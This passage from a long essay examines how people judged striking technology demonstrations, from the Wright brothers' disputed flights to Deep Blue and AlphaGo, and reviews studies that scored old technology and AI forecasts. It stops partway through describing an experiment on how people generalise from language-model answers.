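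By the end of 1904 the brothers had flown for five minutes at a time. On 5 October 1905, in a rebuilt machine, they covered 24 miles in 38 minutes and landed only because the fuel ran out. This one flight was longer than their 105 flights of 1904 combined. By then spectators had started to gather, and the brothers wanted a signed contract before anyone could study the machine. They made one more short flight that month and then did not fly again until May 1908.

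### Fliers or liars

The Wrights described their long flights in letters to France, and a Paris newspaper published one of the letters on 30 November 1905. *Scientific American* responded on 13 January 1906 with *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances* (quoted in Van Hare, 2016). The article noted that Langley's model had never flown more than a mile, and that the Wrights seemed unwilling to give any proof or public demonstration. It also asked how such flights could have escaped the American reporter, who "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face".

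This argument from silence failed because the editors of *Scientific American* overestimated how likely reporters were to cover real flights. A lack of coverage is strong evidence that something did not happen when reporters would almost certainly have covered it. But railway passengers who had seen the machine in the air used to visit the Dayton *Daily News* to ask why it printed nothing about the flights, and its city editor later admitted that the staff had not believed in them. The magazine's editors therefore disbelieved the flights partly because of a lack of coverage that was itself caused by journalists' disbelief.

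On 10 February 1906 the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* declared that the Wrights were "either fliers or liars", the phrase from which Parks (2011) takes the title *Fliers or liars?*. In the longer version given by Science 2.0, the editorial added that it is difficult to fly and easy to say that one has flown. This skepticism was reasonable, given how rarely such claims were true. When the US Army invited bids for a flying machine in December 1907, it received 41, mostly from cranks. According to *The Wright Brothers*, a sympathetic biography, only the Wrights could meet the requirements.

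If one claim in 41 is true, the odds are 1 to 40. To reach even odds, an editor would need evidence that is 40 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The editors of *Scientific American* obtained good evidence by post. The Wrights had named 17 people who had seen them fly, including a bank president. The magazine sent them all a list of questions and received 11 replies. *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances*, published on 7 April 1906, accepted that the brothers had solved "the problem of the century". The replies were not fully independent, because the Wrights had chosen the witnesses, but a hoax would have required 11 people with local reputations to tell the same lie.

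Frank Lahm, an American balloonist living in Paris, had already asked a relative in Ohio, Henry Weaver, to investigate the Wright brothers' claims. According to Early French Flight (2017), the request reached Weaver at a Chicago hotel on 1 December 1905, and a French aeronautical magazine published his telegram confirming the claims that same month.

The US Army took much longer to investigate. In January 1905 the Wrights offered it their machine through their congressman, in a letter describing the 105 flights of the previous year. The board in charge replied that it did not pay for experimental development, and that the machine would first have to reach "the stage of practical operation". The brothers wrote again in October, four days after their 24-mile flight, and the reply opened with almost the same paragraph. On 24 October 1905 the board decided to take no further action until a machine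 had been shown to fly horizontally with an operator on board.

Officers who regularly heard from inventors of perpetual-motion machines had some reason to use a standard reply. But the Wrights were not asking for money in advance. According to *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, in November 1905 they offered the French government a contract for one million francs, payable only after a flight of at least 50 kilometres in no more than an hour. A government could have signed such a contract even if it thought the Wrights' claim very probably false, because it would have lost little if they failed to make the flight.

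The Wrights would not show their machine until a buyer had signed a contract, but buyers wanted to see it first. The British War Office asked for its military attaché to watch a flight, the brothers refused, and in December 1906 Britain decided not to buy. On 10 February 1908 the US Army signed a contract to pay $25,000 if the machine passed tests of speed and endurance with a passenger on board.

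### What changed minds in 1908

The brothers returned to Kitty Hawk that spring to practise. On 1 May a Norfolk newspaper reported that one of them had flown ten miles out over the ocean, although neither had flown yet that year. Several correspondents then went to investigate and hid in the woods with field glasses. One of them, Byron Newton of the *New York Herald*, was "a pronounced skeptic", according to Lancaster, until he saw the machine fly on 11 May. *Scientific American* announced on 23 May that there could be no further doubt.

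Most Europeans were convinced only when Wilbur flew in public at a racecourse near Le Mans, France, on 8 August 1908. Orville began flying for the US Army at Fort Myer, near Washington, on 3 September. The table's 1908 dates and times come from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*.

| Date | Place | Distance | Time in the air | Who watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
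| 17 December 1903 | Kitty Hawk | 852 feet | 59 seconds | Five local people |
| 5 October 1905 | Near Dayton | 24 miles | 38 minutes | A few neighbours and acquaintances |
| 8 August 1908 | Le Mans | About 1 mile | 1 minute 45 seconds | A large crowd, with French aviators and reporters |
| 12 September 1908 | Fort Myer | 71 circuits of the field | 1 hour 14 minutes | Army officers and others |
| 21 September 1908 | Le Mans | 41 miles | 1 hour 31 minutes | A crowd that included the US ambassador |

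The flight that persuaded France was much shorter than the 1905 flight that the *Herald* had refused to believe. It was also unremarkable by the standards of 1908. In January the French aviator Henri Farman had flown a circle of one kilometre, and on 4 July the American Glenn Curtiss had covered almost a mile in 1 minute 42.5 seconds, according to Smithsonian magazine's *1908*. The flight's distance and duration therefore cannot explain the reaction.

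The main difference was control. According to Van Hare, French pilots feared that tilting the wings would make them crash, so they kept level and skidded around corners with the rudder. Wilbur banked steeply and turned wherever he liked. Many members of the Aéro-Club de France, the country's main flying club, were watching on 8 August, and they knew how hard this was. Léon Delagrange, another leading French pilot, conceded "We are beaten" after seeing Wilbur fly figures of eight. By 11 August the reporter for *Le Figaro* was writing that there was no doubt.

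Wilbur flew too often for his success to be put down to luck. He made nine flights at the racecourse in less than a week, then moved to a larger field and kept flying there until the end of the year. He also took up passengers, including the mathematician Paul Painlevé, who flew with him for over an hour on 10 October and could describe first-hand how the machine behaved. By the autumn of 1908, sceptics who could get to Le Mans could watch the flights themselves and no longer had to weigh the word of eleven strangers in Ohio, as they had in 1906.

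On 17 September a propeller broke at Fort Myer and Orville's machine fell from about 75 feet, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The accident ended that year's trials and showed how dangerous flying was, but it gave no reason to doubt that the machine could fly. The Army resumed the tests in 1909 and bought the aeroplane for $30,000, including a bonus for speed. Public opinion had meanwhile changed so much that Wilbur told his brother people were now "ready to believe that we can do everything". On 1 September he had to deny reports that he planned to fly across the English Channel.

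### How much of the disbelief was fair

Observational Epidemiology's *Wrong about the Wright brothers* (2020) argues that the scepticism was justified and short-lived. The Wrights claimed an enormous advance, offered no proof, and did not explain why nobody seemed to have noticed half-hour flights over Ohio. The blog post also points out that they had already attracted some attention: *Scientific American* had written favourably about their gliders in 1902, and Langley had contacted them.

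Specialists took the Wright brothers seriously from the start. Chanute told a scientific meeting about their first powered flights 13 days later. By the end of January 1904, French enthusiasts were building at least six gliders modelled on the Wrights', and that November a British officer travelled to Dayton to ask for a proposal. *Recent Experiments of the Brothers Wright* (1906) records that the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain heard the Wrights' account of their long flights on 15 December 1905. On 6 January 1906, a week before the *Scientific American* article, the *Automotor Journal* (1906) treated the flights as fact, while noting that no photographs of the machine were public.

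Unlike ordinary readers, these people had a reason to revise their expectations. They knew about the gliders of 1902, which had largely solved the problem of control, so a powered flight was the next step in a series they were already following. Readers of the general press had only a headline about two bicycle makers, shortly after the head of the Smithsonian had failed twice.

The brothers' secrecy only partly excuses everyone else. East Carolina University, which has collected the press coverage, says that they deliberately shied away from reporters in 1904 and 1905. But they had invited the press in May 1904, and they flew beside a railway where anyone could see them. They mostly hid the machine's details, especially its control system, rather than the fact that it flew. To keep the machine secret, they stopped flying in October 1905.

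It was reasonable to disbelieve the Norfolk story, which was nearly all wrong, and an unsupported letter printed in Paris. Disbelief became harder to defend after *Scientific American* published the results of its inquiry in April 1906. Yet in early 1908 the *New York Globe* still described the Wrights' claims as awaiting public confirmation. That May, an editor in Cleveland told the sender of a short telegram about their latest flight to "cut out the wild-cat stuff" and refused to pay for the message.

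The newspapers' worst mistake was that few of them sent a reporter to Dayton to check the Wrights' claims. An editor who doubted every such claim would have been right about most inventors, and we remember the Wrights because they were the exception. But even a 2% chance that they were telling the truth would have justified the train fare, because the story was so important.

### What people expected aeroplanes to do

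Once the flights were beyond dispute, people still had to decide how much they would matter. Chanute had addressed this in his December 1903 paper, where he expected the first use to be military, such as surveying battlefields and carrying messages. He thought aeroplanes might also take mail in special cases and that people would fly them for sport, "but they are not to be thought of as commercial carriers". His reason was that weight grows faster than wing area, so the machines would have to stay small. Newcomb had used the same argument against flight itself. Chanute concluded that airships and aeroplanes together would "not materially upset existing conditions".

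The *Globe* took almost the opposite view to Chanute, who thought flight had already come and expected its effect to be modest. It considered a machine that met the Army's requirements a delusion, but wrote that if one existed, it would probably be the most epoch-making invention in history. Such a machine would certainly revolutionise warfare, and possibly passenger transport as well.

The Wrights' expectations were closer to Chanute's. In their January 1905 letter they offered the Army a machine for scouting and carrying messages in wartime. They also thought of exploration, sport and mail to isolated places, but never imagined anyone would fly at night.

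Newcomb returned to the subject in September 1908, and The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) summarises his article. He now accepted that flight was possible, but denied that it would have any important practical use. He argued that an aeroplane could not carry much without unmanageably large wings, and could not stop in the air for repairs. An airship could stop, but it would have to be half a mile long to compete with steamships. Newcomb also thought it almost impossible to hit a ship with a bomb dropped from two miles up. He had already argued in 1901 that flying from Boston to New York would hardly be quicker or cheaper than taking the train, so he did not invent his practical objections to save face.

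Other doubters accepted that flight was possible but thought the aeroplane was the wrong machine or would cost too much. Tesla (1908), the electrical inventor, wrote on 13 September that an aeroplane was doomed if it met a downward gust. Orville Wright had flown one for 74 minutes the day before. Tesla expected a flier based on "principles radically novel" to appear soon and to stimulate commerce as nothing had before. The astronomer William Pickering thought that even if an aeroplane could cross the Atlantic with one or two passengers, the cost would be prohibitive.

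Enthusiasts expected too much of flight in several ways. Some overestimated the airship. Dienstbach and MacMechen (1909), in *The Aerial Battleship*, presented it as a weapon of war, noting that one of Count Zeppelin's had just flown 850 miles in 36 hours, far enough to reach London from Germany and return. German airships did bomb London from 1915, but they burned easily, and aeroplanes replaced them as bombers during the war. Other enthusiasts expected flight to transform society. The historian Joseph Corn, in *The Winged Gospel* (1983), describes Americans whose enthusiasm for aviation resembled a religion. They thought aeroplanes would bring peace and greater equality, and many later expected families to own one as they owned a car.

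Crowds at flying displays were a poor guide to demand for aircraft. More than 250,000 people attended a ten-day flying meeting in Los Angeles in January 1910, according to Air & Space's *The Airplane Changed Our Idea of the World*. But Lancaster cites an estimate that the French company with the rights to the Wrights' machine received orders for only about 25. Licensed firms in Germany and Britain made a few dozen more.

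In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* opened with a reminder that Newcomb had called the aeroplane a mechanical absurdity. The flight refuted Newcomb's 1901 argument, but it also supported what he had said in 1908, because Atwood took about twelve days, much longer than a train.

The military predictions came true first. Italian pilots scouted and dropped small bombs in Libya in 1911, and in September 1914 French and British airmen helped track the German advance near Paris. The First World War then turned aircraft manufacture into a large industry, and the warring countries built well over 100,000 planes. Aircraft had become important to governments, mainly as weapons, within about fifteen years of Kitty Hawk.

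Commercial use took much longer. The first scheduled passenger service by aeroplane opened in Florida on 1 January 1914, carried one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay, and closed within months. The US Post Office began regular airmail in 1918, and for years American airlines depended on mail payments. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, is usually credited with making passenger flights profitable without mail payments. Regular passenger flights across the Atlantic began in 1939, at fares only the well-off could pay. Aeroplanes did not overtake ships on that route, or trains for long-distance travel within the United States, until the late 1950s.

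Someone who watched Wilbur fly in 1908 and forecast an ordinary economy for 1920 would have been right about civil aviation but wrong about the war. Newcomb's and Chanute's doubts about carrying passengers were justified for more than twenty years. They failed eventually because both men had treated the limit on aircraft size as permanent. Later engineers used stronger materials and more powerful engines to fly much faster, and each square foot of a Boeing 747's wing lifted about 90 times as much at take-off as a square foot of the Wrights' 1903 wing.

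## Other demonstrations, and the record of past technology forecasts

The Wright brothers' flights are famous partly because aeroplanes became important, so they are a poor guide to how often a striking demonstration leads to wide change. Suppose inventors give a hundred striking demonstrations and ten lead to wide change. If people remember all ten but only five of the other ninety, two thirds of the demonstrations they remember will have led to wide change, compared with one tenth of all the demonstrations.

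Sceptics' mistakes are memorable too. People still quote Newcomb on flying machines, but hardly anyone quotes the engineers who correctly predicted that some forgotten machine would fail. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observes that most arguments on that question rest on anecdotes. Writers list old forecasts that look prescient to argue that long-range forecasting can work, or ones that failed badly to argue that it can't.

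Adding a few more famous cases cannot correct this bias, because people remember them for the same reasons. These cases can still show whether people misjudged the machine itself or its consequences. To estimate how often forecasters are right, researchers need to score large collections of forecasts that include both the correct and the incorrect ones.

### The chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, physicists at Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split atom released a great deal of energy for its size, and people began to speculate about atomic power. Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in such reactions was talking "moonshine". He had good reason, because so few of the protons hit a nucleus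 that the apparatus used far more energy than it released.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and looked for a way round the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, each reaction could set off two more, and the energy would multiply without further input. Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in 1934, but he did not know which element would work.

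Rutherford had correctly ruled out one way of getting power from atoms. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), itself very sceptical about AGI, warns that showing a technology will never work requires ruling out every possible version of it, including those nobody has imagined yet. Newcomb's calculation about flying machines also failed to do this.

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi, a leading experimenter with neutrons, to take the possibility of a chain reaction seriously. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called it a remote possibility and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him, said he meant ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per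 cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

Fermi's number was not obviously a bad forecast, because nobody had yet measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus gives off. In March 1939 experimenters in New York and Paris found that it gives off several, and Fermi then worked with Szilard on a reactor. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team started the first reactor, beneath the stands of a football ground in Chicago. It produced about half a watt, far too little to light a bulb. But the physicists had shown that the reaction could sustain itself, and they knew from theory how to make it larger.

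The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. In 1939, according to the physicist Edward Teller, Niels Bohr had doubted that anyone could separate enough of the right kind of uranium without turning the whole country into a factory. Bohr was largely right about the effort, since the American project employed more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion, but he had underestimated how much a government at war would pay. The demonstration led to rapid change because a very rich government badly wanted one particular use of the technology.

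### Nuclear power, translation and driverless cars

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it ended up with about a hundred. The forecasters had understood the physics well but misjudged the costs and the market. Reactors worldwide supplied about a sixth of all electricity at their peak in the 1990s, but they were expensive to build, and after 1973 demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected.

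People misjudged an early machine translation system. On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that turned more than sixty Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, as Wang (2015) recounts in a blog post on old predictions. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, thought computers might translate important kinds of text between several languages within three to five years.

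The researchers had chosen the sixty sentences to suit the program, so it could translate them whether or not its method would work on ordinary text. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who complained about the first-step fallacy, had worked on machine translation himself, and in 1960 he described one obstacle to it. To translate "The box was in the pen", one has to know that the pen is a child's playpen because boxes do not fit inside writing pens, and rules of grammar do not supply that knowledge.

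US government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation by 1966, when the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that machines were slower and less accurate than human translators and cost twice as much. The committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and American funding then collapsed. Its judgement was right about the next decade but a poor guide to later progress. By 2016 Google's free translation service had more than 500 million users. It relied on programs that learned from large collections of translated text, rather than on hand-written rules like those used in 1954.

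*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* lists failed forecasts about driverless cars from 1958 and 2016. Between those years, the US defence research agency DARPA held three races for them. In March 2004 the best vehicle covered just over seven miles of a desert course of about 140 miles. On 8 October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and in November 2007 six finished a course of about 60 miles through the streets of a closed air base, among other traffic.

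Progress from seven miles to 132 in nineteen months was evidence that the technology was improving fast, and it encouraged very confident forecasts. In 2016 the president of the taxi company Lyft expected autonomous cars to provide most of its rides within five years, and Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021, but neither happened.

The races tested whether a vehicle could complete one course once. A commercial service has to cope with rare events. American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a 60-mile race could provide almost no evidence that a vehicle was as safe as a human driver. Engineers had to find the rare problems by driving millions of miles, and one serious accident could set a company back by years. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, about a year after a Cruise car dragged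 a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

Waymo, which grew out of a Google project that several of the racers had joined, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By its own count, it provided more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas in February 2026. Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in China in late 2025. Both services have paying customers but still account for a tiny share of road transport. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, about as far as Americans collectively drive in twenty minutes.

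### Chess and Go

People disagreed about whether a machine that could win at chess or Go must be generally intelligent, and many had made up their minds before the matches. Hardly anyone disputed that computers had won, or expected the victories themselves to change the economy.

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon and Newell expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessed that a program that could beat anyone would have to be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

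On 11 May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½, thirty years later than Simon and Newell had forecast. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess, and it could not do anything else. Hofstadter had changed his mind the year before, when an earlier version won one game against Kasparov. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the *New York Times*. He now thought a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings.

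Hofstadter's change of mind was reasonable, although AI researchers often complain that sceptics move the goalposts in this way. In 1979 he had thought that a machine without general intelligence had almost no chance of beating a champion, so a win would have been overwhelming evidence of general intelligence. Deep Blue's design showed that a narrow machine with fast enough hardware was in fact quite likely to win. This defence depends on knowing how the machine works, because a sceptic who decides after every success that a narrow machine was likely to achieve it, without looking at the method, can explain away any success.

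Commentators soon turned from chess to Go, an East Asian board game in which a player usually has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Deep Blue's method could not search so many possibilities. A *New York Times* article of July 1997 suggested that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. In the same article, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, thought such a victory might take a hundred years or longer. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed in 2014 that it would take about ten.

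In March 2016, less than two decades after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in Seoul. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and by playing against itself, so it relied less than Deep Blue on knowledge that programmers had written in by hand. This made it better evidence of progress to come. In 2017 a successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. DeepMind then used neural networks to predict the shapes of proteins, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work.

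AlphaGo could only play Go, so the prediction in the *Times* failed, as Hofstadter's had. But the learning methods behind it turned out to be useful for problems unrelated to games, so people who correctly saw the program as narrow were wrong if they also dismissed its methods.

The match drew a much stronger reaction in East Asia than in the United States. Two days after it ended, the South Korean government announced that it would invest one trillion won (about $860 million) in AI over five years. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, writes that more than 280 million people in China watched the match, and calls AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Far fewer Americans play Go, and in the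 United States the match was mainly a technology story.

Opinion still differed between countries in a Pew survey from 2019 and 2020, in which 69% of South Koreans and 65% of Japanese called the development of AI a good thing for society, compared with 47% of Americans. Pew did not ask about AlphaGo, and the gap may well have existed before the match. China's plan probably had other causes too, including the US government's October 2016 reports on AI.

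The match was equally informative about AI on both sides of the Pacific, but people who had played Go since childhood understood better how hard the feat was, so they had more reason to be surprised. Go's place in Korean and Chinese culture also made the defeat matter to people who would never have read about an AI benchmark. This gave their governments a reason to respond, regardless of what the match showed about AI.

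### What researchers found when they scored old forecasts

Several researchers have checked old technology forecasts against what happened. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with the outcomes. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Richard Albright, 2002) scored a list of 100 innovations from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested which kinds of forecast are most accurate. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extended that work to other subjects and to forecasts at least ten years ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored predictions from the 1990s about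 the year 2020.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Predictions by Americans, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to fulfilment | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Eight judges rated it, on average, at least a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
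| Mullins | 435 forecasts, 128 of them about technology | Happened close to the predicted date | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts of military technology | A working system existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | Average score of 76% |

Fye and Mullins, who worked on both projects, defined "close" as within 30% of the forecast period on either side. If someone predicted in 1970 that an event would happen in 2000, it had to happen between 1991 and 2009 to count as close. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead, but Mullins found almost the same success rate for ten years (34%), 11 to 20 years (33%) and longer periods (36%). The definition may explain this disagreement because it gives longer forecasts more room for error, with a margin of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year forecast.

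Kott and Perconti's figure of 76% is far higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts more than ten years ahead, but the two studies measured different things. Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full marks if any technically advanced country had tested a working system, put one on sale or used one experimentally by 2020, even if the system had arrived much earlier than the forecaster expected. They deliberately ignored how many armies had bought it, because armies may not buy a weapon until they need it. The figure therefore measures whether forecasters foresaw a capability, not whether they foresaw how widely it would be adopted. The ten assessors were all civilian scientists employed by the US Army, and the study appeared two years before the 2020 deadline.

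Mullins draws the same distinction with flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then was wrong.

Forecasters seem to find it easier to predict what machines will do than what effects they will have. Wise reports that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. In Mullins's sample, only 18% of forecasts about the economy were right, the lowest share for any subject. More than half of those forecasts came from scenario exercises, a method that also did badly on other subjects, so Mullins could not tell whether the economy is simply harder to predict. The forecasters in both studies were mostly trying to predict gradual progress, and neither study tested forecasts made in response to a demonstration.

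Accuracy also varied by field. Wise's figures for 18 fields range from 18% right for housing to 78% for new materials, according to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with no more than half in any other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with average scores of 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protective equipment. Albright suggested that by 1967 computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, so forecasters had a steady trend to extend.

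Other trends from the same period soon slowed. According to Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, anyone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more change than came. Electronics was the only field in which they would have expected too little.

Forecasts that extended a numerical trend did better than most. Mullins found that 48% of them were right, compared with 16% of those that relied on expert opinion, though nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This fits the case of Fermi and Szilard, who could discuss whether a chain reaction was possible but had no trend from which to estimate a date.

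People can also extend a trend in the wrong way. In 2005, the physicist Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to the growth of US internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that it has since passed 90%. The futurist Ray Kurzweil instead expected exponential progress to continue across many technologies, and the blogger Dan Luu judged only 7% of Kurzweil's predictions accurate. Fisher and Severini argue that much of the dispute over whether AI will transform society comes from such differing readings of technological history, and that technical expertise cannot settle it.

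### Too early or too late

The studies do not support a simple correction to forecasts, such as adding ten years to every date. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-term forecasts. In Wise's sample, predictions that things would stay the same were as accurate as predictions of change.

Mullins calculated error as the number of years between an event's predicted date and its actual date. An event that still has not happened has no actual date, so its forecast counts as a failure but not as one that came too early. The forecasts as a whole could therefore lean towards predicting too much, even if the measurable errors are evenly balanced between early and late.

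Kahn and Wiener expected too much. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he admits that the wording is ambiguous. Albright's judges rated human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the worst forecasts, and "pervasive business use of computers" among the best.

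But a list of predicted technologies can be wrong only by predicting too much. Albright could not count the inventions that Kahn and Wiener left out as errors, and Kott and Perconti acknowledge the same gap in their own study. They regard failing to predict a technology as just as serious as predicting one that never arrives. Rutherford made the first kind of mistake, which none of the studies of lists would have counted.

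Many forecasts in the samples are also too vague to score. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that the growth of the internet could make that true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody can find the data to check them. In an extension of the project behind Fye's paper, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Nobody knows whether the rest were equally accurate.

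Muehlhauser's most important objection is that the studies have no good standard of comparison. A forecaster can be right every time by predicting only obvious things, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. A 40% hit rate could reflect great skill if the questions were hard, or very little if they were easy. Fye and Mullins compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses, but Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the 2018 study, did not find the comparison convincing. Most of the forecasters also did not say how confident they were, so we cannot tell whether a 40% hit rate should have surprised them.

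### Predictions about AI before 2020

The best-known study of AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), used a database of 257 predictions from the 1950s onwards, of which 95 gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a human's. No such AI existed when the study was written, so every predicted date that had already passed was wrong, and a hit rate would have been of little use. Armstrong and Sotala instead reduced each dated prediction to a single median date and compared the results. The dates contradicted one another, and the most common forecast was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

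If people in 1960 and people in 2010 both expected AI in about twenty years, this suggests that forecasters learned little from the progress in between. It does not show that the most recent forecasts were wrong, since someone who made the usual prediction in 2012 expected AI between 2027 and 2037.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, a result that other writers often repeated. Armstrong and Sotala got this result by misreading a column in their spreadsheet, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and some people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

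Armstrong also sorted the predictions by profession. Among researchers who worked specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. Only 8% of the AGI researchers' predictions were more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% for the other AI researchers. The groups are small, but the people who had chosen to work on AGI were clearly more optimistic.

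AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests that optimistic people are more likely to enter a field, and that early dates are more likely to be published. It estimates that drawing forecasters from an optimistic group brings the median predicted date forward by around two decades, and that relying on voluntary public statements instead of surveys brings it forward by less than a decade. A collection of published predictions can therefore make a profession look more optimistic than it was.

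Polls from the time support this. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that only 1% chose ten years, while 19% chose fifty and 25% more than fifty. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 participants voted on the earliest date by which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. 41% said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41% said it would never happen. The question is so broad that nobody can yet score the answers, but "never" was much easier to defend in 2006 than it is now.

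## Experiments on how people generalise from what they see

Old forecasts record what people expected of a technology, but rarely the evidence behind those expectations. In an experiment, researchers can choose the evidence. They can show someone an AI system succeeding or failing at one task and ask, before and after, how well it would do at another.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for how a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly changes after they see it answer a different one. Someone who watches a model solve a college physics problem may trust it with elementary mathematics but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

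To measure this, the researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a second question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard sets of AI tests, on subjects such as law, mathematics and literature. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

In a pilot that paired questions at random, most pairs changed nobody's beliefs. The researchers therefore trained a program to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and mostly showed people those. The program's predictions suggest that people revise their beliefs more often after a model gets an answer wrong (46% of the time) than after it gets one right (32%). For example, people may start to doubt a model's knowledge of chemistry if it gets a simple question about colours wrong, but they are unlikely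 to change their minds about that knowledge if it gets the question right.

Both patterns could help explain why narrow demonstrations barely move most people's expectations. Demonstrations nearly always show the AI succeeding, and most of the work that matters for economic growth looks unrelated to the task being demonstrated. Whether people are right to infer so little depends on how closely the AI's abilities are actually connected.

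### When a better model does worse

People decide where to use a model partly by generalising from what they have seen it do, so a more capable model can produce worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the second model handle multivariable calculus may give it all three kinds of problem, and if there are equal numbers of each, it will get a third of them wrong. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic will see no errors.

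The researchers then checked whether something similar happens with eight real models. They scored each prediction as

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

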